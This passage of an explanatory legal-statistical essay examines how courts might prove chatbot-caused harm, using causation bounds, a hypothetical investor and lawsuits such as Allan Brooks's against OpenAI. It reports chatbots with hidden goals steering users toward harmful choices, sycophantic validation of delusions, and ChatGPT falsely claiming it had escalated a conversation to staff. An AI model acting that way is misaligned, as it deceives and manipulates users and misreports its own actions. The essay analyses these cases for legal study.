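Suppose the electrician's expert runs that experiment and finds that the chatbot makes people the electrician's age more likely to invest. The company can accept the result and still deny that the chatbot changed his decision. As Scheines (2008) explains in *Causation, Truth, and the Law*, whether it did depends on what he would have done without the chatbot, which nobody saw.

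An average shift of 3 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved 3 points, which would seldom change what anybody does. It could also mean that three people in 100 went from complete opposition to complete support.

The same is true of risks. *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation* (Gold, Green and Sanders, 2016), a teaching text for law students, points out that an exposure that multiplies risk by 1.5 on average may multiply it by 5 for a tenth of people and by only 1.1 for the rest.

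### The probability of causation

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much an experiment can reveal about the probability of causation, the chance that someone harmed after an exposure would have escaped the harm without it. Let *a* be the rate of harm among people with the exposure and *b* the rate among people without it, and let chance decide who gets the exposure. Then

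(*a* − *b*) ÷ *a* ≤ probability of causation ≤ (1 − *b*) ÷ *a*.

If the left side is negative, the lower bound is zero. If the right side is more than 1, the upper bound is 1.

Suppose 30 of 100 people make a ruinous investment after talking to a chatbot, and 20 of 100 similar people do so without it. At most 20 of the 30 would have invested anyway, so the chatbot caused at least 10 of the 30 investments, or 33 per cent. It could have caused more. If it talked 25 people into investing and 15 others out of it, there would still be 30 investors, but the probability of causation would be 25 in 30, or 83 per cent. The probability could be as high as 100 per cent.

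If the rates are 50 and 20 per cent, the lower bound rises to

(0.50 − 0.20) ÷ 0.50 = 60 per cent.

The lower bound is the exact value when the exposure never prevents the harm. That assumption is reasonable for many poisons but doubtful for conversations, since a chatbot that praises a restaurant too eagerly may put some people off. One of the health experiments by Akbulut and colleagues included people who had no preference between two food supplements or already leaned towards the one Gemini was promoting. Among them, those who talked to the version with only a hidden goal were less likely to strengthen their preference than those who read cards. The conversation must therefore have prevented this change in at least some people whom the cards would have moved. An expert on chatbots should therefore present the lower bound as a minimum.

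### Why some courts look for a doubled risk

The lower bound exceeds one half when *a* is more than twice *b*. Since a civil claimant must show that causation is more likely than not, some American courts have looked for a doubled risk in cases about medicines and chemicals. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, a page on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, lists many examples. In one, from 2001, a federal court in New York said that sufficient epidemiological evidence requires a ratio above two.

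Gold and colleagues reproduce a case that shows the rule's effect. A man died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after working for the fire department in Burlington, Vermont, for 36 years, and his estate claimed workers' compensation. The trial court found that only two of eight studies showed a doubled risk for firefighters, and it excluded the estate's experts. Vermont's supreme court upheld the decision in 2010 and called the doubled risk a helpful benchmark. Two dissenting justices noted that the man had fought fires for far longer than most, had lacked protective equipment and did not have the immune disorder that is the main other risk factor. His risk might therefore have been well above the average in the studies.

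The rule also gives odd results across a group. Gold and colleagues ask what would happen if everyone with the exposure and the disease sued. With a ratio of 3, they would all win, although a third of them might have fallen ill anyway. With a ratio of 1.8, they would all lose, although the exposure had caused at least 44 per cent of the cases.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the 1980s that a ratio below two does not show that the exposure probably had no effect on a given person. One reason is that the exposure may protect some people while harming others, as in the example of 25 and 15 investors. Another is that it may bring forward a harm that would have come later. Morfeld (2004), in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure*, imagines two exposed people, each with an unexposed twin. One exposed person dies early, and his twin dies later but still during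 the study. The other pair survives. Half of each group has died, so the ratio is 1 and the lower bound is zero, yet the exposure hastened the only death in the exposed group. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, says that courts count an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later, and calls it a common fallacy to treat the excess rate as the probability of causation.

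Timing could matter to the electrician too. If the chatbot only made him invest six months sooner, a simple count of investors would miss its effect on him. But without the chatbot, he might have noticed the empty tables during those six months and kept his money.

Schachtman Law defends the rule, calling Greenland's objections speculative and arguing that, for many exposures, researchers now design studies around how risk varies between people. No such research appears to exist for chatbots.

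Greenland and Robins seem right about the mathematics, and the defenders have a fair point about the burden of proof. A claimant whose only evidence is a ratio of 1.5 has shown a probability of at least 33 per cent, which is not enough to win. But the company can't use that figure to show that causation was unlikely. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court ruling about smoking, explains that when the ratio is below two, the statistics alone do not settle whether causation is more likely than not, and a court has to weigh them with all the other evidence.

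To show that causation was unlikely, the company would need an upper bound below one half. That can happen when most people would make the harmful choice without the chatbot. If 90 per cent of people invest after using the chatbot and 60 per cent invest without it, the probability of causation lies between 33 and 44 per cent.

### The formula applied to an experiment

The experiment by Sabour and colleagues provides the kind of rates used in the formula. It compared a neutral chatbot with one that had a hidden goal of steering people toward a harmful option.

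| Outcome | Hidden goal (*a*) | Neutral (*b*) | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 61.4% | 28.3% | 54% to 100% |
| Financial: preferred a harmful option at the end | 85.1% | 51.6% | 39% to 57% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 42.3% | 12.8% | 70% to 100% |
| Emotional: preferred a harmful option at the end | 63.0% | 34.2% | 46% to 100% |

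A claimant's lawyer would quote the first row and the company's lawyer the second. The second row is the better guide to financial loss, because the first includes people who switched from one bad purchase to another and might have lost money either way. But a claimant who can prove he initially favoured the good option differs from many people in the second row, and the published figures do not give a separate rate for people like him.

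The 54 per cent figure is also uncertain. If every decision is treated as independent, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 66 per cent, and the real uncertainty is probably greater because each participant made three decisions. The paper's abstract also reports different rates from its table, and the abstract's rates give a lower bound of 43 per cent.

The result supports a fairly narrow claim about people who resemble the participants, talked to a chatbot with a hidden harmful goal and then switched to a harmful purchase. If nothing else is known about such a person, it is slightly more likely than not that a neutral chatbot would have led to a different outcome. The electrician can't use this figure, because nobody has shown that his chatbot had such a goal. The figure also comes from a comparison with a neutral chatbot, whereas he might otherwise have used no chatbot.

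#### People who choose to use a chatbot

The formula assumes that exposure is assigned at random, but outside experiments people choose for themselves. Tian and Pearl show how much this can matter with an invented lawsuit over a painkiller. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, so the simple lower bound is 12.5 per cent. When patients choose for themselves, half take the drug, and 2 of every 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users.

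The experiment implies that 14 in every 1,000 of all patients would die without the drug, or 28 in 2,000. In a group of 2,000, the 1,000 non-users already account for all 28 deaths, so none of the users would have died without the drug. The drug therefore caused both deaths among the users, and the probability of causation is 100 per cent, eight times the simple lower bound.

Tian and Pearl made up these numbers to illustrate the point, and real data would rarely be so tidy. For chatbots, self-selection could raise or lower the figure. Some people who ask about an investment have already decided and want encouragement, so they would probably have invested anyway. Others are unsure, and the answer may influence them more than it would a paid volunteer.

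### Evidence about one person

The judges' manual that American federal courts used in 2000 described applying group studies to an individual claimant as "beyond the limits of epidemiology", according to Schachtman Law's *Risk and Causation in the Law*. Good evidence about one person can greatly change an estimate based on group statistics, though a weak clue shouldn't displace a strong statistic. An old passage about dice, quoted on the same page, overstates this by claiming that the slightest real evidence of how a particular throw came out would outweigh all the odds.

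Suppose we sort the participants in the experiment with rates of 30 and 20 per cent by what they intended beforehand, and half were already inclined to invest. In that half, 38 per cent invest with the chatbot and 36 per cent without it. In the other half, the rates are 22 and 4 per cent. The overall rates are still 30 and 20 per cent, but the lower bound is now about 5 per cent for someone who was already inclined to invest and 82 per cent for someone who was not. In *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, Kuroki and Cai (2012) use this kind of sorting to narrow Tian and Pearl's bounds without further assumptions.

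Personality is a much weaker guide than intention. Sabour and colleagues tested 27 characteristics of the participants and their decisions, including age, trust in AI and emotional stability. In the financial decisions, only low self-esteem was significantly associated with worse changes of mind. With 27 tests, chance alone would produce about one such result. A claimant's expert would therefore have little evidence for calling the claimant "the suggestible type".

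| Evidence | Suggests the output changed the decision | Suggests it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Intention recorded beforehand | The person had planned something else | The person had already decided |
| Timing | The decision came soon after a particular answer | It came before the answer, or months later |
| Wording | The person gave a reason found only in the output | The reason also appears in an earlier source |
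| Advice from others | Others advised against it, and the output answered their objections | Others were pressing for the same decision |
| Earlier similar choices | The person had always been cautious | The person had taken similar risks without a chatbot |
| Conduct after learning the truth | The person tried to undo the decision at once | The person carried on as before |

### The electrician's records

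Suppose the electrician's pension is worth $180,000. In January he texts his sister that he will lend his friend "ten thousand, no more". On 3 March he opens the conversation by asking the chatbot whether he would be mad to put in the whole pension. On 12 March his daughter emails him five reasons not to. He pastes them into the chatbot, and the output contains an answer to each. On 21 March the output includes a forecast that he will have his money back within 18 months, whereas the friend's business plan had given three years. The next day he writes to his friend, "I'm in for all of it, should be paid back in 18 months", and transfers the money.

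In 2019, without consulting a chatbot, he put $15,000 into a cousin's garage and lost most of it. This June, an accountant points out that the chatbot's forecast left out the rent. He asks his friend for the money back that evening.

The text to his sister is probably the best evidence, because he wrote it before the conversation and with no lawsuit in mind. It also limits the loss he can attribute to the chatbot to $170,000, because he would probably have lent $10,000 without it. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove the tightest possible bounds for exposures and outcomes with more than two values, which would suit a choice between investing nothing, a little or everything.

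The "18 months" ties the decision to a particular answer, and the friend's plan rules out the most obvious other source. His daughter's email is harder to interpret. He may have listened to her if the chatbot had not answered her objections, or he may have already made up his mind and been looking for replies. His request for his money back suggests the forecast mattered to him, though by June he may also have seen that the restaurant was empty.

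A rough calculation shows how these pieces combine. In the experiment imagined for him, 20 per cent of people would invest the whole pension after discussing it with the chatbot, against 10 per cent of the others. The lower bound is exactly 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 18 to 70 per cent. Take 50 per cent as a starting point, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose the January text is three times as likely to come from a man whom the chatbot persuaded as from one who would have invested anyway. Suppose the "18 months" is twice as likely, and the loan to the cousin half as likely. The odds become

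1 × 3 × 2 × ½ = 3 to 1,

or 75 per cent. Without the text to his sister, they would fall back to 1 to 1, and he would lose.

These multipliers are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that no clue repeats another. A court would not accept 75 per cent as a measurement. But the exercise shows which document the case depends on, and the company's lawyer can dispute each multiplier separately.

#### Hindsight and memory

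Everyone in court will know that the restaurant closed. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told some people how a little-known historical conflict had ended and asked them to judge how likely each possible ending had been. They gave the ending they had been told a higher probability than people who had not been told, and most didn't realize that this knowledge had affected their judgment. A juror may likewise think the investment was so obviously foolish that only a manipulative chatbot could explain it. The comparison group matters because people invested in friends' restaurants before chatbots existed.

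The electrician will probably testify that he would never have invested without the chatbot. He may be sincere, but he stands to gain from saying so, and people can be wrong about their reasons even when they have nothing to gain. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most failed to notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

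His lawyer should therefore write down his account before he rereads the conversation, since rereading it will suggest reasons he may not have had at the time. If he mentions the 18 months unprompted, that is some evidence that the figure influenced him. If he remembers a guarantee that isn't in the log, the lawyer should be cautious about the rest of his memory. The lawyer should be equally careful with accounts from his daughter and his friend. The daughter may remember her warnings as firmer than they were, and the friend, who took the money, may prefer to blame the chatbot.

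The company may point to messages in which the electrician thanked the chatbot for its help, but these prove little. In the financial decisions that Sabour and colleagues studied, 87 per cent of people who used the chatbot that had only a hidden goal described it as helpful.

### Does a free choice break the chain?

Even if the chatbot was a but-for cause, the company can still argue that the electrician made a free choice as an adult. Experiments can't answer this argument. Gold and colleagues separate factual cause, which evidence can establish, from proximate cause, which is a judgement about how far liability should extend. Some limit is necessary because factual causes can be very remote. They point out that if a couple has a child who becomes a pilot and crashes a plane 20 years later, the couple's decision to have the child is a factual cause of the crash.

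But a free choice does not always set that limit. American courts generally hold a defendant responsible for another person's act if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct wrongful. Several areas of law cover wrongs that cause harm only through the victim's own decision.

**Fraud.** A swindler is liable even if the victim chose to hand over the money. In the English case *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), the directors of a company misstated what they would do with borrowed money. The lender admitted he had also relied on his own mistake about his security, but he won because the false statement had helped persuade him. Fraud requires someone who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. The electrician would need evidence that people at the chatbot's company set out to deceive users, or knew the chatbot was giving false forecasts and let it continue.

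**Negligent misstatement** covers carelessness, so it comes closer to his case. In *Esso Petroleum v Mardon* (1976), Esso told a prospective tenant that a petrol station would sell 200,000 gallons a year. He doubted the figure, but signed after Esso's experienced representative reassured him. The station sold far less, and he lost his money. The English Court of Appeal held Esso liable, despite his initial doubts and although the decision to sign was his own. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* rested on similar law, and the passenger's choice to buy the tickets did not defeat his claim.

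The company would answer that Esso knew the petrol trade and was negotiating a lease, whereas a general chatbot has no special knowledge of one restaurant. It would also cite its disclaimer. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), which established this kind of liability in England, the bank was not liable because it had given its opinion "without responsibility". American law usually also requires the claimant's reliance to be justified, and a court may reduce the damages if the claimant was careless too. These objections seem a more serious problem for the electrician than the general argument about free choice.

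Under the doctrine of **undue influence**, courts can set aside a gift or contract if one person used another's trust to dominate the decision, even if the victim understood the transaction. In England, a court may presume such influence if there was a relationship of trust and the transaction calls for an explanation. Three weeks of daily reassurance might begin to look like such a relationship. But the usual remedy is to undo the transaction, and the electrician's money went to his friend, not to the company that ran the chatbot. The doctrine would fit better if the chatbot had persuaded him to buy something from that company.

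## Psychological and financial harm after long conversations

A company's argument that the user made a free choice is weaker if the conversation made the user ill. On 6 November 2025 two American litigation groups, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, filed seven suits alleging that ChatGPT had made users ill. Four of the suits concern deaths, and the claimants in the other three survived. Tech Justice Law's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) lists involuntary commitment, damaged professional reputations and debt among the survivors' harms.

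Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old from Wisconsin, had a theory about travelling faster than light. *ChatGPT Is Just Too Dangerous for Teenagers* (Olson, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's output described it as among the "most robust" systems ever proposed. He later spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals, according to Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his case. Hannah Madden, 32, worked for a technology company and was interested in new age religion. Tech Justice Law alleges that ChatGPT's outputs convinced her that her friends were not real and that she was not human, and pushed her to quit her job. TechCrunch reported that she ended up $75,000 in debt. Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, believed for about three weeks that he had discovered mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments.

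### Allan Brooks's three weeks

Brooks's conversations are the best documented of the three. Most of what follows comes from Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his case, so it is one side's selection from a very long transcript.

Brooks, 48, had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes, and sometimes to complain about life. In May 2025 he asked it to explain pi in simple terms and got a correct answer. He then remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and the output called this "incredibly insightful". Outputs soon described his idea that numbers change over time as revolutionary and named it "chronoarithmics". Within a week, an output recommended a paid subscription so that the two could work "almost like lab partners", and he bought one.

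He asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real. When he asked if he sounded delusional, the answer was "Not even remotely crazy." Just before 3 a.m. on 13 May, the model generated an assurance that this was not role play and that he had cracked 1024-bit encryption keys. On 19 May he wrote that his brother thought he was having some sort of mania. The reply included the words "This isn't delusion. This is discovery", along with an acknowledgment that he had barely slept for days.

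According to the complaint, he used ChatGPT for over 300 hours in 21 days, more than 14 hours a day. He forgot to eat, withdrew from his family and did his job badly. With ChatGPT's help, he wrote to warn the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other bodies, and he added "independent security researcher" to his LinkedIn profile. When nobody replied, ChatGPT generated a message saying that a security agency was probably watching him.

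Then he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which estimated that the chance of it being true was close to zero. When he confronted ChatGPT, its outputs at first supported the theory, but by the evening of 24 May they said that none of it had been real.

The way Brooks's belief ended is good evidence of causation. If one sceptical answer from Gemini could end it, ChatGPT's answers were probably sustaining it, and a sceptical answer from ChatGPT to one of the 50 earlier questions might have ended it sooner. OpenAI can reply that his brother's scepticism had not ended it, and that by the time Brooks tried Gemini, he had been waiting for replies that never came and may have been ready to stop believing.

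Brooks will find it harder to prove his financial loss. He seeks an unspecified sum, according to The Logic. As a recruiter who sent strangers warnings about broken encryption, he may well have lost clients, but he will need their names or financial records from before and after, as Wolf River Electric does. Brooks is alive, but one paragraph of the complaint alleges conduct that "directly caused fatal injury", so parts of the complaint seem to come from a template.

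The complaint quotes ChatGPT's apologies at length and treats them as a sign of what OpenAI knew. They are as unreliable as Gemini's supposed admission in Starbuck's case, and some were false. For example, ChatGPT told Brooks that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI's staff for review, which it could not do. An email from an OpenAI support agent, which told Brooks that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards", is better evidence because a person wrote it on the company's behalf. However, an agent who had read only Brooks's emails would not know what had caused his beliefs.

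### OpenAI's defences and the state of the cases

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. OpenAI's main legal argument since then has been that ChatGPT is a "software based service," as quoted in National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

Whether ChatGPT is a product matters because the seller of a defective product is liable without proof of carelessness. In California, unlike in most states, once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks (*Barker v. Lull Engineering*, 1978). If ChatGPT is a service, Brooks has to prove negligence. His remaining claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, could get him an injunction and perhaps a refund of his subscription fees, but not damages.

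The closest ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a death. The company argued that its chatbot was a service, that its output was protected speech and that it owed users no duty of care, according to slides from George Mason University (2026). Ideas and expression usually do not count as products, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed product claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind California's judges.

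Her distinction will be hard to apply to flattery, because training a model in a way that makes it flatter people is a design choice, but the flattery reaches the user as words. Brooks's lawyers will want to focus on the training, the memory feature and the follow-up questions, while OpenAI's lawyers will want to focus on the content of particular sentences.

On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge put twelve suits, including those of all three survivors, into a coordinated proceeding. OpenAI supported the coordination, and the order paused the cases until a trial judge took over (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). By 1 December, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT caused any claimant's illness.

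The newer suits include those of Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege psychosis after months of use, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). Another suit is closer to the electrician's case and involves no illness. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports that a California business owner says he relied on ChatGPT for legal and business advice and ended up with defective confidentiality agreements. He alleges that OpenAI misrepresented how reliable the advice would be.

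State governments have an easier task, since they often don't have to prove that a particular user was harmed. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over unfounded safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their examples of harm include encouraging delusions and giving poor tax advice. Brooks could not collect any penalties the states win, but documents that become public in their cases might help him.

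### Analysing the transcript

New York Times reporters Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman obtained the full history of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT in 2025 and reported that ChatGPT's side runs to more than a million words. No jury will read that much, so an expert has to condense it.

The expert can code the messages by writing definitions, such as "tells the user that he is exceptional", and having two people label a sample separately. If they mostly agree, a model can label the rest, provided that its labels match theirs on messages it has not seen. Even experts can disagree on labels. When OpenAI had clinicians grade replies to users in distress, the clinicians agreed with one another between 71 and 77 per cent of the time.

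Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, ran the company's published classifiers on one of Brooks's conversations, which contained more than 200 replies. The classifiers flagged 83 per cent of the replies for excessive validation, 86 per cent for unwavering agreement and 91 per cent for affirming that the user was unique. The complaint reproduces these results.

These figures are striking, but the rate varied between conversations, according to a note on Adler's chart, and the complaint shows only this one. The complaint also lacks a comparison, which it needs because a chatbot may agree with a user who is right. Brooks's chats from 2023 and 2024 could provide one. If the classifiers flagged 30 per cent of the replies in those chats, that would support his allegation that the product changed. OpenAI would answer that the subject had also changed, from recipes to a theory of everything.

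Some chatbot behaviors are easier to count than flattery. Rita Chesterton, who sued in 2026, says she repeatedly told ChatGPT to stop ending its replies with questions or suggestions, but that it kept going back to them, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*. An expert can count how many of the 100 replies after such a request ended that way, and few people could dispute the count.

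Coding can also show whether the model praised a user before he made grand claims, in which case it may have led him to them, or only afterwards, in which case it may have been following him. But even a perfect count describes only the conversation, not its effects. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Jared Moore and colleagues coded 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. About 15 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21 per cent of theirs. The researchers chose these people because they reported harm, so the study can't show how many others received similar messages and came to no harm.

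#### Other versions and other models

An expert can test whether a particular version was at fault by giving the same text to several versions. The complaint emphasizes an April 2025 update that OpenAI admitted had made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic". OpenAI said it withdrew that update before May, when Brooks's trouble began, so his expert has to test the version he used. The expert could give each version his question about sounding delusional, with everything that came before it, and collect 100 replies. If his version reassured him 90 times and a later one 35 times, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI could have built a safer model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the test may require a court order for the old model, its instructions and the memories it had stored about him.

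Hill and Freedman also had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 take over Brooks's conversation at several points, and both replied much as ChatGPT had. Yet Gemini had dismissed the theory when Brooks described it in a new conversation. The responses probably differed because models tend to continue the pattern of the text they are given, and the original conversation contained hundreds of pages in which an assistant praised the theory.

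OpenAI can use this result to argue that ChatGPT was no worse than its rivals. The result seems at least as useful to Brooks, because it suggests that the length of a conversation is a hazard in itself, and that sending his claims to a fresh copy of the model that had not seen the earlier praise might have been a simple and effective precaution.

Replaying the conversation from its first message would avoid that influence, but Brooks's second message responded to ChatGPT's first reply and might make no sense after a different one. The expert could have another model play Brooks, but its instructions would determine how gullible the simulated Brooks was, and the real Brooks might have ended the conversation at a point where the simulated one continued.

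### Counting distressed users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can change the figure considerably. Brooks's complaint includes acute suicidal ideation in this category, but OpenAI counted suicidal conversations separately.

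The World Health Organization estimates that about 0.3 per cent of people have schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users resembled the world's population, 2.4 million of them would have it even if no chatbot had ever harmed anyone. OpenAI estimated how many people's messages showed signs of illness in a given week, but not when the illness started.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, used a model to sort 1.5 million conversations with Claude by their potential to "disempower" the user, meaning to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. It found a severe potential to distort beliefs about reality in roughly one conversation in 1,300, value judgements in one in 2,100, and actions in one in 6,000. Users tended to rate conversations with this potential more favourably than others, which may help explain why training on users' ratings produces models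 that flatter them. But the researchers mostly could not see what people did afterwards. The rates also can't show how many people had such conversations, because one person may have many.

Clinicians can identify individual cases of harm, but not how common it is in the population. A Danish group led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often by reinforcing delusions. The true number could be higher, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Because all 38 were already psychiatric patients, their records are better evidence that chatbots can worsen mental illness than that they can cause it.

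None of these counts compares users with similar people who did not use a chatbot, and vulnerable people may seek out long conversations. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps less, talks more and takes up grand projects, so they would probably spend their nights talking to a chatbot even if it had no effect on them.

Comparing heavy and light users can mislead if illness leads to heavy use. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 heavy users show signs of psychosis, as do 100 of 100,000 light users. The rates are 0.5 and 0.1 per cent, so heavy use seems to multiply the risk by five. But if 40 of the 50 were light users who became heavy users only after they fell ill, then only ten fell ill after becoming heavy users. That is about 0.1 per cent, so heavy use no longer seems to raise the risk.

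Ethics rules forbid testing whether chatbots cause psychosis by trying to induce it, but OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of milder effects in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most reported more loneliness and dependence at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topics, but participants chose how long to talk, so the finding doesn't establish that longer use caused the loneliness or dependence.

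### Was the claimant already ill?

A claimant's psychiatrist has to start with the claimant's own history, by reading medical and work records from before the conversations, interviewing relatives, and asking about earlier episodes, family history, sleep, medicines and drugs. "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis, so the psychiatrist has to choose an established one, such as a manic episode or brief psychotic disorder, and explain why it began when it did.

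Two professionals who considered Brooks's case disagreed about whether he had been psychotic. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford who read hundreds of pages of his chats for the New York Times, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She also thought it notable that he had been using cannabis, which can cause psychosis. Brooks said he had smoked it for decades without trouble. His therapist, who met him only after the episode, did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional.

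That disagreement could hurt Brooks's case whichever of them is right. If he was manic, OpenAI can blame an illness or the cannabis. If he wasn't, he was a healthy man who believed something false because a chatbot told him it was true, and a psychiatric injury becomes harder to claim.

Time-stamped conversations give the expert a minute-by-minute record of the patient's thoughts, which psychiatrists rarely have. If Brooks slept normally and wrote sensibly until the praise began, that would suggest that an episode was not already under way. His brother could say when he first noticed a change in Brooks. The expert should also ask what happened when the conversations stopped and whether the symptoms came back when they resumed, as doctors do with a suspected drug reaction.

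Even that test can give an ambiguous result. Psychiatrists in San Francisco published the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe, during long sessions with a chatbot, that she could communicate with her dead brother. She recovered in hospital, later returned to the chatbot and fell ill again. But the doctors could not single out the chatbot as the cause, because she had also been taking a stimulant and going without sleep before the first episode, and had stopped her antipsychotic before the second.

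The absence of a previous diagnosis is also weaker evidence of causation than it sounds, because nearly everyone lacks one before a first episode of mental illness. Irwin, who is autistic, had no previous diagnosis of mental illness, according to Steakin (2025), in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*.

#### Vulnerable claimants

Prior illness does not by itself defeat a claim. Under the *eggshell skull rule*, a defendant is liable for the full injury even if the victim was unusually vulnerable, so someone who carelessly taps a man with a thin skull is liable for the whole fracture. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a 2026 suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT worsened his delusions. If he proves that OpenAI wronged him and that this worsened his illness, OpenAI cannot reduce the damages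 by arguing that a healthier user would not have been harmed.

The eggshell rule concerns how much harm a defendant must pay for. The claimant must still prove that the defendant did something wrong and caused the harm. For emotional distress without physical injury, California courts also ask whether a "normally constituted" person could have coped, a test from *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980). A claimant whose distress came entirely from an unusual sensitivity may fail this test, in which case the eggshell rule would not apply.

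A defendant also does not have to pay for illness that would have happened anyway. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder whose episodes usually put her in hospital for 10 days might spend 40 days there after a month of encouragement from a chatbot. If she would not have had the episode without the chatbot, she can claim for all 40 days. If she would have had an episode anyway and the chatbot prolonged it, she can claim for the extra 30.

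Her history can help the expert choose between these explanations. If she has had one episode every five years, the chance that one would begin in any particular month is under 2 per cent, so coincidence is unlikely. But the calculation does not rule out that the episode began first and caused the month of chatting, so the expert has to go back to the time stamps to check.

### Laws that change the burden

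The California cases are being delayed by the question of whether software counts as a product. The revised EU Product Liability Directive settles this by treating software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. The directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but an older system may come under the new rules if a company substantially changes it, for instance with an update.

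The directive's preamble describes "medically recognised" psychological damage as certified harm that affects a person's general state of health and could require treatment. If Irwin lived in Germany, his two months in hospital would be good evidence of such harm. Brooks might fail, because his own therapist did not think he had been psychotic. Financial losses that follow from a recognised injury also count, so Madden could claim for her lost wages, and perhaps her debts, if an illness caused them. The electrician did not fall ill, so he could not claim for his pension. The directive does not cover damage to reputation or breaches of privacy, so the bookkeeper and the caretaker must rely on other laws.

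A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, if the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

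Nobody yet knows what damage is typical for a chatbot, so claimants will probably turn to the presumption for technically complex cases. It lets a court presume the defect as well as the causal link, but only if proving them is still excessively difficult after disclosure. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with medical records showing that the illness began before the conversations.

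Companies may still argue that a harmful answer is information, which is not a product according to the new directive's preamble. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old directive, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes. The comparison with a chatbot seems poor when the system's memory and training encouraged a delusion over three weeks, but fairly good for a single wrong answer about tax.

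#### California's two statutes

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, defined as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. ChatGPT might qualify, although the law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Operators must have a protocol for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts, and must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

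Someone injured by a violation can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. The $1,000 minimum removes some of the difficulty of putting a dollar value on distress, but the claimant must still show that the violation caused the injury. Even if the law had been in force in 2025, it would have done very little for Brooks, because he was an adult, he knew that ChatGPT was a machine, and none of these duties concerns delusions.

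AB 316, in force since the same day, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. So OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that no employee chose the words "Not even remotely crazy." The statute expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so OpenAI could still argue that Brooks was already becoming ill, or that he should have listened to his brother.
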